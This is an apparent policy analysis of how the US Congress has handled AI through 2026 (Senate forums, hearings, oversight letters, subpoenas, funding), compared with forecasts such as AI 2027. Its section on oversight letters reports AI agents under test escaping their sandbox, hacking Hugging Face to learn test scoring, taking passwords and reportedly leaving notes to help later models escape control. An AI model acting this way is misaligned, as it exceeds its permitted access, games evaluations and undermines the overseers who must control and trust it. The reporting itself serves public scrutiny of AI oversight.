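The recommendation on sexual deepfakes had the clearest path to a statute. The roadmap supported considering legislation on the distribution of intimate images without consent. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, a month after the roadmap. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Klobuchar had attended several of the forums. But the roadmap gave the subject only one mild sentence, and deepfakes of schoolgirls were already in the news, so the senators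 would probably have written the bill without it.

Another success is easier to trace to the hosts than to the forums. In October 2023 the hosts introduced a bill that included a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws in AI systems. The defense act that President Biden signed in December ordered the Pentagon to create such a program. The hosts had written their bill by about the time of the second forum, so the later forums can't have contributed much to it.

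Other recommendations reached a committee vote. At the July 31 meeting, the Commerce Committee also approved the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to shared computing power, and the Future of AI Innovation Act. Both appear by name in the roadmap, and neither became law before that Congress ended. Schumer had named elections as one of his highest priorities, but Klobuchar's bipartisan bill to ban deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates also failed. The Rules Committee approved it the day the roadmap came out, but a Republican senator objected when she asked to pass it by unanimous consent in July, and it had not become law by the 2024 election.

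The copyright forum gives a better idea of why bills stalled. The actors' union wanted a federal right over a person's voice and likeness, as in the NO FAKES Act, then a discussion draft. The film studios' association liked the aim but wanted stronger protection for free speech, and objected to labels on AI-made scenes in movies. The sponsors have since introduced the draft as a bill, but it had not advanced further by August 2026. Guests at the privacy forum largely agreed that AI rules needed privacy rules, but Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive privacy law.

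### Delay or preparation

The argument that the forums delayed legislation begins with how long the process took. Nearly 11 of the Congress's 24 months passed between Schumer's announcement and the roadmap. By then fewer than eight months remained, in a presidential election year. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule throughout, as no supporter of a frontier bill did in 2025 or 2026. He had also bypassed the committees to save time, then handed the work back to them. After the last forum, Rounds said, "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in."

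The delay mattered only if it held up a bill that would otherwise have moved, though, and it is hard to find one. Blumenthal and Hawley had only a framework, and their subcommittee held its own hearing on AI rules the day before the first forum. Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced a bill on labeling AI content on the day of the second. Committees kept working too. The roadmap came after more than 50 hearings as well as the nine forums, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024). The delay is most likely to have hurt the election bill, since an earlier start would have left more time before November, but the bill would still have needed unanimous consent or days of floor time.

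A more serious weakness was that the forums involved only the Senate. Republicans controlled the House, and any law would have needed Speaker Johnson's help. Senators spent eleven months finding agreement among themselves, which did nothing to secure that help. WFDD reported that Schumer planned to meet Johnson about the roadmap once it was out.

The evidence that the forums prepared legislation mostly concerns individual senators. Angus King attended sessions in November 2023 and Maggie Hassan attended the one on national security, and both later sponsored the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Cruz and Thune in September 2026. These efforts may not have resulted from the forums, because senators already interested in AI were the most likely to attend. The account of Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, is better evidence because she had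 expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot. Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president took part, also credited the forums with educating policymakers, but complained that the roadmap played down or left out important public interests.

The forums were less useful for finding out what senators could agree to enact. Every guest at the first one raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and Young later said he was surprised by how little disagreement there had been. But the question was too broad to reveal the disputes that matter in drafting a bill, such as who regulates and which companies are covered. A month after the roadmap, the Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) offered policy frameworks that could form the basis of legislation, so an outside group was still doing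 work that the forums were supposed to speed up.

The forums probably taught some senators a good deal and held up little legislation, because little was ready. But they fell well short of Schumer's promise of legislation within months.

### What members have used later hearings for

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP held the hearing at which Raja Krishnamoorthi played his clip from *The Matrix*. One witness, Mark Beall, was a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He described two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another that humanity is running against time toward superintelligence. According to the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he wanted Congress to set up a classified program to test for weapons risks and loss of control. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a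 country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that everyone else would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had scared the hell out of many of his colleagues.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* judged the mood more grounded and more likely to last than that of spring 2023. Some evidence supports this. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who asked that day about AI systems automating AI research, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu a year later. In between, though, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which is a more immediate reason for the bill. Members also used the hearing to publicize other bills. Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, introduced one that day to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government. Krishnamoorthi also announced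 that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Congress hasn't voted on the AGI Safety Act.

At the House Oversight subcommittee roundtable of April 16, 2026, each member aired a different worry, from energy use to chatbots handling government data, according to a news account reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might be engineering humanity's own destruction. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether making pornographic images of a real person with AI should be illegal. Eleven months earlier, Congress had made it a crime to publish such images but not to create them, so he may have been asking about that gap.

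Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at an information-gathering event that he didn't "have faith in this institution" to put sensible guardrails in place. He was stating the hearings-without-law assumption. His remark is weak evidence of how Congress behaves, since a Democrat in the minority had reasons to say it whether or not it was true. But the belief can help bring about the result, because people who expect a law to fail have less reason to spend months on one.

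At a House cybersecurity hearing on June 4, 2026, members were responding to an order Trump had issued two days earlier. It directed officials to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and a voluntary system for early government access to them. The subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, praised the order and said the federal cybersecurity agency's performance under it would be a central oversight question, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Beall had asked Congress for a classified testing program a year before, and Trump's order provided a partial version. Ogles's opening statement did not ask for binding duties on developers, though Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act the same day.

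A week later, on June 11, Democrats and other members of the Senate Banking Committee used an AI hearing to demand a markup of a bipartisan bill to stop advanced chips reaching China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). The minority can't schedule a markup, but it can draw attention to the chair's refusal to hold one. Jensen Huang had declined to testify that day, though he had met privately with the committee's Republicans in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

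### Jensen Huang testifies

Huang finally appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He had resigned from Nvidia on November 12 over an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China, and returned 11 days later after the White House intervened. US officials say the woman had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang says he doesn't believe she was a Chinese agent, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the hearing, Warren thanked the chair, Tim Scott, for holding it in public, three years after she objected to the private forum that Huang attended (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

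Huang told the committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). This wasn't new to Congress, because Beall had told the House 17 months earlier that an estimated 100,000 advanced chips had entered China this way in a single year. But after this testimony, Nvidia's chief executive could no longer deny it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang also disclosed two calls from Trump while Trump was out of office.

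A public hearing is a clumsy way to establish facts. Before Huang's Senate hearing, Kennedy told reporters, "I've only got five minutes. I could use five hours," according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*. House members had already questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours and interviewed Nvidia's top lawyer separately the next day. The lawyer told them that the Megaspeed executive had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia, which Huang hadn't mentioned, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Members learned this by questioning both people in private. The 2023 forums were also private, but their guests did not testify under oath and nobody was trying to expose false or incomplete answers.

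In the days before the hearing, Nvidia also began requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips. Moolenaar had introduced a bill by June 2025 that would make companies verify where their advanced chips are. A company can therefore adopt something close to a proposed rule while the bill is pending, although Nvidia also faced Justice Department subpoenas and may have been responding to those. A voluntary measure is easier to drop than a legal requirement once senators lose interest.

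By the next day, negotiators had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the defense bill. The act predated the scandal, so the hearing can at most have made the act harder to remove. Members still had no consensus on frontier safety. AP reported that they hadn't even decided whether to create a new Senate committee to bring the AI debate into one place. Schumer had set out to solve roughly the same problem of a scattered debate in 2023.

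### Hearings at the speed of the scenarios

None of the scenarios shows a public hearing that fails to produce a law, though the October 2027 investigation in *AI 2027* comes close. Hearings on frontier AI have so far produced none. In the three and a half years after Altman asked for a licensing agency, no committee marked up any of the seven proposals to bind frontier developers, while committees did mark up bills on research, deepfakes and chips. The shortage of law after hearings is therefore specific to frontier AI, the subject on which the scenarios depend most, rather than true of AI in general.

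The scenario's timing holds up well too. Congress questioned Huang within three weeks of his resignation, so subpoenas in the same month as a leak are believable. Laws take much longer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the clearest match to a roadmap recommendation, became law 20 months after the first forum. The same delay from October 2027 would last until June 2029, long after the AIs have decided the outcome in either ending. A reader in December 2027 couldn't yet tell whether an investigation would eventually produce a statute.

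*AI 2027* leaves out the possibility that a bill is already pending when witnesses testify, as the AI OVERWATCH Act was in 2026. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, two months after the fictional leak. If a committee had approved a bill on frontier AI earlier in 2027, the members who call stopping AI their top priority could try to attach it to the defense bill. If they succeeded, the President would have to choose between vetoing the defense bill and accepting a limit on OpenBrain.

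## Oversight letters and subpoenas

Members of Congress who can't pass a bill or schedule a hearing can still write to a company and ask what happened. Many did in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The episode is the closest real parallel to October 2027 in *AI 2027*, when Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers in the same month as a leak. In 2026, members instead sent OpenAI letters, which it could mostly disregard with few consequences.

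### From a letter to contempt

Any member can send an oversight letter, alone or with colleagues. The recipient may answer late, in part or not at all. After David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly ruled out a federal bailout of AI, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to him in November 2025 seeking a commitment from the administration. Ten weeks later he still hadn't replied, as Warren (2026) noted in a separate letter to Altman about OpenAI's finances.

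A letter from a committee chair is no more binding, but the chair can follow it with a hearing or a subpoena. Answering it carelessly is also riskier, because knowingly giving false information to a committee's investigation is a federal crime even when nobody is under oath, though leaving a question unanswered usually isn't.

A company can instead offer a private briefing, where its staff answer members' questions. Members can get sensitive details this way, such as unfixed security flaws. But the company chooses which staff to send, they usually aren't under oath, and the public may never learn that the briefing took place.

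Only a committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, while Senate committees generally require the consent of the senior minority member or a majority vote. Minority members can therefore ask a company anything, but they need help from the majority to compel an answer, which they occasionally get. In July 2025, Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked a House Oversight subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and her motion passed 8–2 because three Republicans voted for it.

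Anyone who defies a subpoena risks being held in contempt of Congress. If the committee and then the full chamber vote for contempt, the case goes to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The penalty can be up to a year in prison, but it may come years later. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, defied a House subpoena in October 2021 and went to prison in July 2024. The Senate can also ask a court to order someone to comply. In 2016 it voted 96–0 to do so against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-ads website.

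Most recipients comply long before contempt proceedings, so contempt matters mainly as a threat. The threat is weaker if the President supports the recipient, as he does in *AI 2027*, because the Justice Department answers to him.

### The first letters to OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got online anyway, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, coordinating through a message board they weren't supposed to have. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), which summarized an assessment by the research organization METR.

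Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. Congress's first contacts with the company were voluntary and private. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, invited Altman to his office, and his spokesperson wouldn't reveal the agenda (The Next Web, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Altman met lawmakers in the last week of July (The American Bazaar, *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident*, 2026). Around then he conceded that OpenAI's agents might have hacked other systems (Kanchwala, *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*). OpenAI itself disclosed on July 28 that its models had got into accounts on other companies' services, so it is hard to tell whether the meetings brought out anything new.

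On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not noticed in real time. They requested no documents, set no deadline and didn't mention a subpoena. If the briefing took place, it was probably private, so outsiders can't judge what it achieved.

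On August 10, Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats, including Ramirez and Lee, asked for much more. They sent Altman 23 questions, many in several parts, gave him two weeks to answer, and asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident publicly. According to the text from Rep. Casar's office (2026), they asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, how often in the past year its internal agents had acted outside their authorized limits, and whether any model had left notes to help later models escape the company's control, as Reuters had reported.

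On the same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Johnson for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies under oath. They complained that Anthropic had taken months to notice its own models' hacks. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Johnson could grant their request. Johnson doesn't appear to have scheduled the hearings.

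OpenAI replied to the 23 questions on August 31, a week late. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient in a follow-up letter on September 2. He wrote that OpenAI had referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and hadn't released the logs. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported instead that the company had provided some of the logs. Casar's account is probably more reliable, since he received the reply.

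Casar listed nine points that OpenAI had not answered, and set a new deadline of September 15. He still wanted to know:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing
- what lay behind Reuters' reports of disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests
- what risk level it had assigned to the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place
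- how many times in a year its internal agents had overstepped their limits, and whom it had told
- whether it had informed law enforcement or any government agency
- what instructions and scoring incentives it had given the agents
- whether it had found every unauthorized action, and how it knew
- what had happened to the data and passwords that the agents took
- whether it would guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, and stop pursuing AI that improves itself until it could

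Some of these questions are hard to answer honestly. No company could guarantee that an incident will never recur, and METR listed whether there was a broader pattern as an open question. But OpenAI could have said in a sentence whether it had told the police, or which risk level it had given the models. Withholding those answers is harder to excuse than withholding raw logs, which might reveal security flaws that other hackers could use.

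### The Senate joins in

Blumenthal and Hawley, who had worked together on AI proposals since 2023, each wrote to Altman on September 9. Blumenthal asked seven questions and wanted answers by September 24. He was concerned about reports that OpenAI had limited what METR and Redwood could examine, and about nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal (2026) also asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra six days earlier, after admitting that it was harder to monitor than previous models. He used the letter to promote his bill, which he said would require independent audits.

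Hawley's letter carried more weight because he chaired the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. He announced a formal investigation, asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by October 1, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had kept the test running after its researchers knew the agents were misbehaving. According to MeriTalk, he also objected that the outside investigators couldn't query the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity.

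On September 10, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they would need to assess OpenAI's models. In response to the senators, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Casar had already rejected much the same answer. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to Blumenthal's or Hawley's questions.

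Hawley held a hearing on September 30, the day before his deadline. He said Altman had declined his invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators heard from METR's president, Chris Painter, who said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, also testified, describing a future in which companies put AIs in charge of building the AIs that build other AIs.

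Nobody from OpenAI was there to explain why the test had continued. Altman's refusal brought him some bad publicity, and the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Hawley could have tried to subpoena him. The minority would probably have consented, since Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was calling for faster action on AI. Hawley may have wanted to see OpenAI's answers first, or expected resistance from other Republicans. Much of his party and the White House disagreed with his views on making developers liable for harm.

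Casar wrote again on October 29, this time with 19 other House Democrats. OpenAI had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after reportedly checking their phones and finding disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the House members wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also wanted him to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due on November 13.

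### Who did issue subpoenas

By early December 2026, no congressional subpoena to OpenAI or Anthropic had become public, and no executive from either company was known to have testified to Congress under oath about the incidents. However, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on the day of Hawley's hearing, as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

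In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also planned to seek testimony from their top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The commission did not need a vote in Congress to take either step.

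New York's city council got AI companies to testify under oath earlier than Congress did. On October 5, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered its questions, though the first three companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after the council subpoenaed it. OpenAI sent its head of policy development and operations rather than Sam Altman. The council speaker, Julie Menin, complained that none of the four witnesses could give a number for the risk of a catastrophe.

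Congress also moved quickly against an AI company, though it was the chipmaker Nvidia. Within a day of Jensen Huang's resignation in November, the Senate Banking Committee asked him and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify or face subpoenas (Pringle (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). Huang, who had declined to testify in June, appeared this time and also answered questions from House members under the threat of a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

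According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged under oath in his private session with House members on December 1 that American AI chips had reached China in violation of export rules, which he had previously denied. Huang also said that he had been regularly deleting his messages, including those with President Trump, and promised to keep them from then on. The committees obtained a White House memo that gave him guidance on his testimony. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) also reported that Nvidia had announced the day before that it would hire a chief compliance officer.

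Witnesses under oath can still say they don't remember, truthfully or not. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". A chair can also keep members out of a session. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said its Republican chair, Rick Crawford, had withdrawn the committee from the session. Himes could only promise to pursue the matter the following year.

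### Compared with October 2027

The table compares the *AI 2027* scene with the two episodes of 2026. The Nvidia case shows what Congress does when it is willing to compel testimony, though the case was unrelated to rogue AI.

| | *AI 2027*, October 2027 | OpenAI, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A leaked memo warns that a model may be working against its makers | Two companies disclose an attack by AI agents | The chief executive resigns amid a smuggling investigation |
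| Speed | Subpoenas within the month | First letter 10 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Hawley's probe after 50 | Subpoena threat within a day, sworn testimony after 19 |
| Instrument | Subpoenas | Letters with deadlines, and an invitation to a hearing | Invitations backed by the threat of a subpoena |
| Targets | Administration officials, executives and safety researchers | Altman | Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer and the Commerce Secretary |
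| Party lines | Many legislators, especially in the opposition | Mostly Democrats, with two Republican subcommittee chairs | Republican chairs and senior Democrats together |
| Result | The White House creates a joint committee | Partial answers and a voluntary accord at the White House | Admissions and promises under oath |

The OpenAI case resembles the scenario's trigger, while the Nvidia case resembles its response. Concern about China is one possible explanation for the difference. At Hawley's hearing, according to Liu, the Democrat Gary Peters and the Republican Joni Ernst both worried that slowing AI development would help China. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China would let AI agents operate freely, given how tightly it restricts the internet. In Nvidia's case, fear of China was the reason to investigate. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, told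 anyone looking for bipartisanship that they had found it, according to the transcript Hendrix published.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's defenders make the same argument about China that Peters and Ernst made, and Congress issues subpoenas anyway. The OpenAI record makes the subpoenas look optimistic, but the fictional memo leaks from a company that has been hiding its best model, while OpenAI had announced its incident and let outsiders examine part of it. Members who believe a company is concealing something have a better reason to compel testimony. The memo also concerns a model that already does most of the company's research, so the danger would be much greater than in July 2026.

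The scenario's list of targets plausibly includes administration officials. Mollman and Feldman reported that the Senate Banking Committee had authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he failed to appear voluntarily on December 17. Republicans ran that committee, and Lutnick was a member of Trump's cabinet, so a subpoena to an official of the President's own party is possible even without a change in control of Congress. Such a subpoena is easier after control changes. Meeks planned to hold more public hearings once Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027, and he wanted Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio among the witnesses.

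The real list includes no safety researchers. Outside experts testified willingly, but the three people OpenAI fired would have been more obvious counterparts to the scenario's alignment team. A subpoena can help such witnesses because a confidentiality agreement with an employer isn't a valid reason to defy it. Those who are afraid to volunteer information can also say that Congress compelled them to provide it.

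### Did the letters achieve anything?

Mother Jones argued that Hawley's investigation looked more like a mild concession to public anger than a path to meaningful regulation. OpenAI's behavior gives that view considerable support. The company missed Casar's first deadline, left nine points unanswered and faced no legal penalty for either. It had little reason to fear a penalty, since Casar couldn't issue a subpoena and Hawley could have sought one but evidently hadn't.

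OpenAI disclosed a great deal that summer, but the letters did not prompt most of it. OpenAI gave its conference talk on August 6, four days before Casar's letter. The METR and Redwood assessment came out on August 26, two days after his deadline, but the researchers had already spent six days at the company, and journalists were pressing for the same information. In a footnote to its reply to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but declined to describe them. That limited acknowledgment is the clearest information in the reply that can be traced to the letters.

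Casar and his colleagues got no commitment on self-improving AI either. OpenAI said on September 9 that it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal sent their own letters the same day, but OpenAI was responding to much more than letters that week, including an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the industry's conduct. The comparison with Nvidia suggests that the threat of compulsion matters more than the number of questions. Huang promised under oath to keep his messages, and Nvidia announced its compliance officer the day before he testified.

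The letters were more useful for putting OpenAI's answers on record. Casar's sixth question on August 10 was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. According to the October letter, which cited the *New York Times*, two employees had told executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply didn't mention those warnings. The omission would have been easy to miss without Casar's question, and a committee with subpoena power could now put the same question to witnesses under oath.

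By the tests for the assumption about oversight letters, the OpenAI case mostly supports the idea that Congress goes no further than writing letters. Hawley's hearing is an exception, though it didn't force the company to do anything, since the company could stay away. No subpoena followed, and the bill most closely tied to the break-in, the AI Kill Switch Act, was already before the House when Casar wrote his first letter. The Nvidia case contradicts the assumption if it is meant to cover Congress and AI in general. *AI 2027* therefore doesn't exaggerate what Congress can do in a month, but it assumes that members would treat a dangerous model as seriously as they treated smuggled chips.

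## Emergency appropriations: money as Congress's fast response

Scenarios that show Congress doing little else about AI still show it providing money. Congress sends money to displaced workers in *AI 2027*, authorizes research on controlling AI in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, and finances a vast government project in Aschenbrenner's forecast. These scenarios assume that Congress, though too slow to write rules, will quickly approve large sums once AI looks like an emergency. Congress has done this in past emergencies, but it had not done so for AI by early December 2026, and several of the large sums in the news were only requests or authorizations.

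### Permission to spend and money to spend

Congress deals with spending in several kinds of law, and not all of them provide money:

- An authorization permits an agency to run a program and often names a sum, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress appropriates it.
- A regular appropriation provides money through the yearly spending bills, for a fiscal year that starts on October 1.
- An emergency appropriation provides money outside that cycle. Congress labels it an emergency so that it doesn't count against limits on ordinary spending.
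- Mandatory spending comes from laws other than the yearly spending bills. Congress can pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

When the annual appropriations bills are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at about the previous year's level and generally bars them from starting new programs.

Journalists often blur the difference between authorizing and appropriating. On July 22, 2026, the House passed the annual National Defense Authorization Act by 216 votes to 212, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that it would allocate more than $1 trillion to the Pentagon. Because the bill was an authorization, the Pentagon would still need an appropriations bill to receive the money. Authorized and appropriated amounts can differ widely. In 2022 Congress authorized $15.6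 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal 2024, but it later appropriated about $9.1 billion.

### From three days to two years

On September 14, 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks, both chambers passed a $40 billion emergency appropriation with no votes against it. President George W. Bush, who had asked for half that amount, signed it on September 18. New rules took a little longer, and in November Congress moved airport screening from private contractors to a new federal agency.

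The 2008 financial crisis fits the scenario writers' assumption better. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. Two weeks later the House voted down a $700 billion rescue for the financial system, and the stock market plunged. Congress passed an amended version on October 3, 18 days after Lehman failed, but it didn't finish rewriting the rules for banks until July 2010, 22 months after.

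President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, and signed the CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion, two weeks later. The Senate's 60-vote threshold applies even in a crisis, and Democrats used it to block the bill twice in procedural votes, but the delay lasted only days and the Senate then passed it 96–0. Only part of the act was an appropriation in the strict sense, since most of the money went out as loans, tax relief, unemployment benefits and checks of up to $1,200 per adult.

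Congress attached conditions to some of the money. Large companies that took Treasury loans couldn't buy back their own shares, and airlines that took payroll money had to avoid layoffs until the end of September. Companies could avoid these conditions by refusing the money, so the conditions were much weaker than a safety law. Still, spending bills can carry rules, and a scenario in which Congress only pays may leave them out.

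Money for chip factories took far longer. Senators introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020, and Congress put most of it into the defense act that became law in January 2021, which authorized the programs but did not fund them. The Senate voted for about $52 billion in June 2021, but members spent another year arguing over the larger package on competition with China that contained the money. President Biden signed the $52.7 billion appropriation on August 9, 2022, 26 months after the first bill. A worldwide chip shortage had been idling car plants for much of that time.

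Congress voted forty times as much in 2020 in about a fiftieth of the time, so the size of the sum doesn't explain the difference. Members had no deadline for acting on the shortage, and most voters experienced it as a long wait for a car. In September 2001 and March 2020, members could not plausibly go home without voting.

### Two emergencies in 2026

Congress has moved slowly on funding for more recent emergencies. The US began its war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller told House appropriators that operations had cost $29 billion, and on June 24 the White House requested an $87.6 billion emergency supplemental, including $67.1 billion for defense (Lackey 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). On November 20, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described government spending negotiations as deadlocked, partly over war funding. Some Democrats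 wanted to use a spending bill to end the war.

In mid-November a technical failure led to a nationwide ground stop. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy then formally asked Congress for $50.1 billion in emergency money to overhaul air traffic control. Steptoe reported that Republicans and Democrats in both chambers were skeptical, and that senior members of the relevant committees wanted a detailed briefing on the root cause before approving anything.

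The ground stop resembles many plausible AI emergencies more closely than the attacks of 2001 do. A complicated system fails, the public notices, and officials ask for a very large sum before anyone can fully explain the failure. Outside investigators did not publish an account of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face until August 26. If members of Congress insisted on knowing the cause first, an emergency appropriation after a similar incident would wait at least that long.

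Both cases have other explanations. The parties disagreed about whether the war should continue, and Duffy's request reached an outgoing Congress with weeks left and a government shutdown approaching. Still, the two cases are reason not to assume that Congress normally votes as it did in 2001 and 2020 when a President calls something an emergency.

### The $32 billion target

In 2024, four senators proposed emergency funding for AI even though there was no emergency. Their roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation and encouraged appropriators to draft emergency language to cover the gap between that level and actual spending. The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which had proposed in 2021 that the government double its non-defense AI research budget each year until it reached that amount in fiscal 2026.

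Congress never passed such a bill. It funded fiscal 2025 with a full-year continuing resolution, which left little room for growth, and fiscal 2026 ended without anything close to the target. The sum was ambitious, at more than three times the National Science Foundation's entire budget. In June 2026 Darío Gil, the Energy Department undersecretary who leads the administration's effort to use AI in science, was still saying that Congress had to appropriate more for research. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, doubted that American leadership in science was compatible with a four-decade decline in public research spending.

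The roadmap is fairly good evidence that enthusiasm for AI isn't enough to get money from Congress. Its sponsors came from both parties, and one of them led the Senate. They didn't get the money they requested, even though they weren't asking anyone to accept new duties.

### The Pentagon's $46 billion

The largest federal AI request came from the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion under a heading that combines AI with a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. News reports often treated the whole sum as AI money, although at least $2.3 billion was for systems that serve the network. Another $6.8 billion would build AI tools into military equipment and office work, and $2.2 billion would pay for research.

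The remaining large item was $46 billion for what officials called a sovereign AI arsenal, meaning computing infrastructure that the government would mostly own. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War criticized the scattered clusters of AI chips that offices buy as they need them. It wanted regional computing centers at home and abroad, some next to military headquarters, and portable computing units for troops in the field. According to DefenseScoop, the department planned to install its first chips and supercomputers in newly built data centers, so even quick approval would not have produced computing power quickly. This item is the closest in the budget to Aschenbrenner's government project, though it would not merge any labs or make the Pentagon a developer of frontier models.

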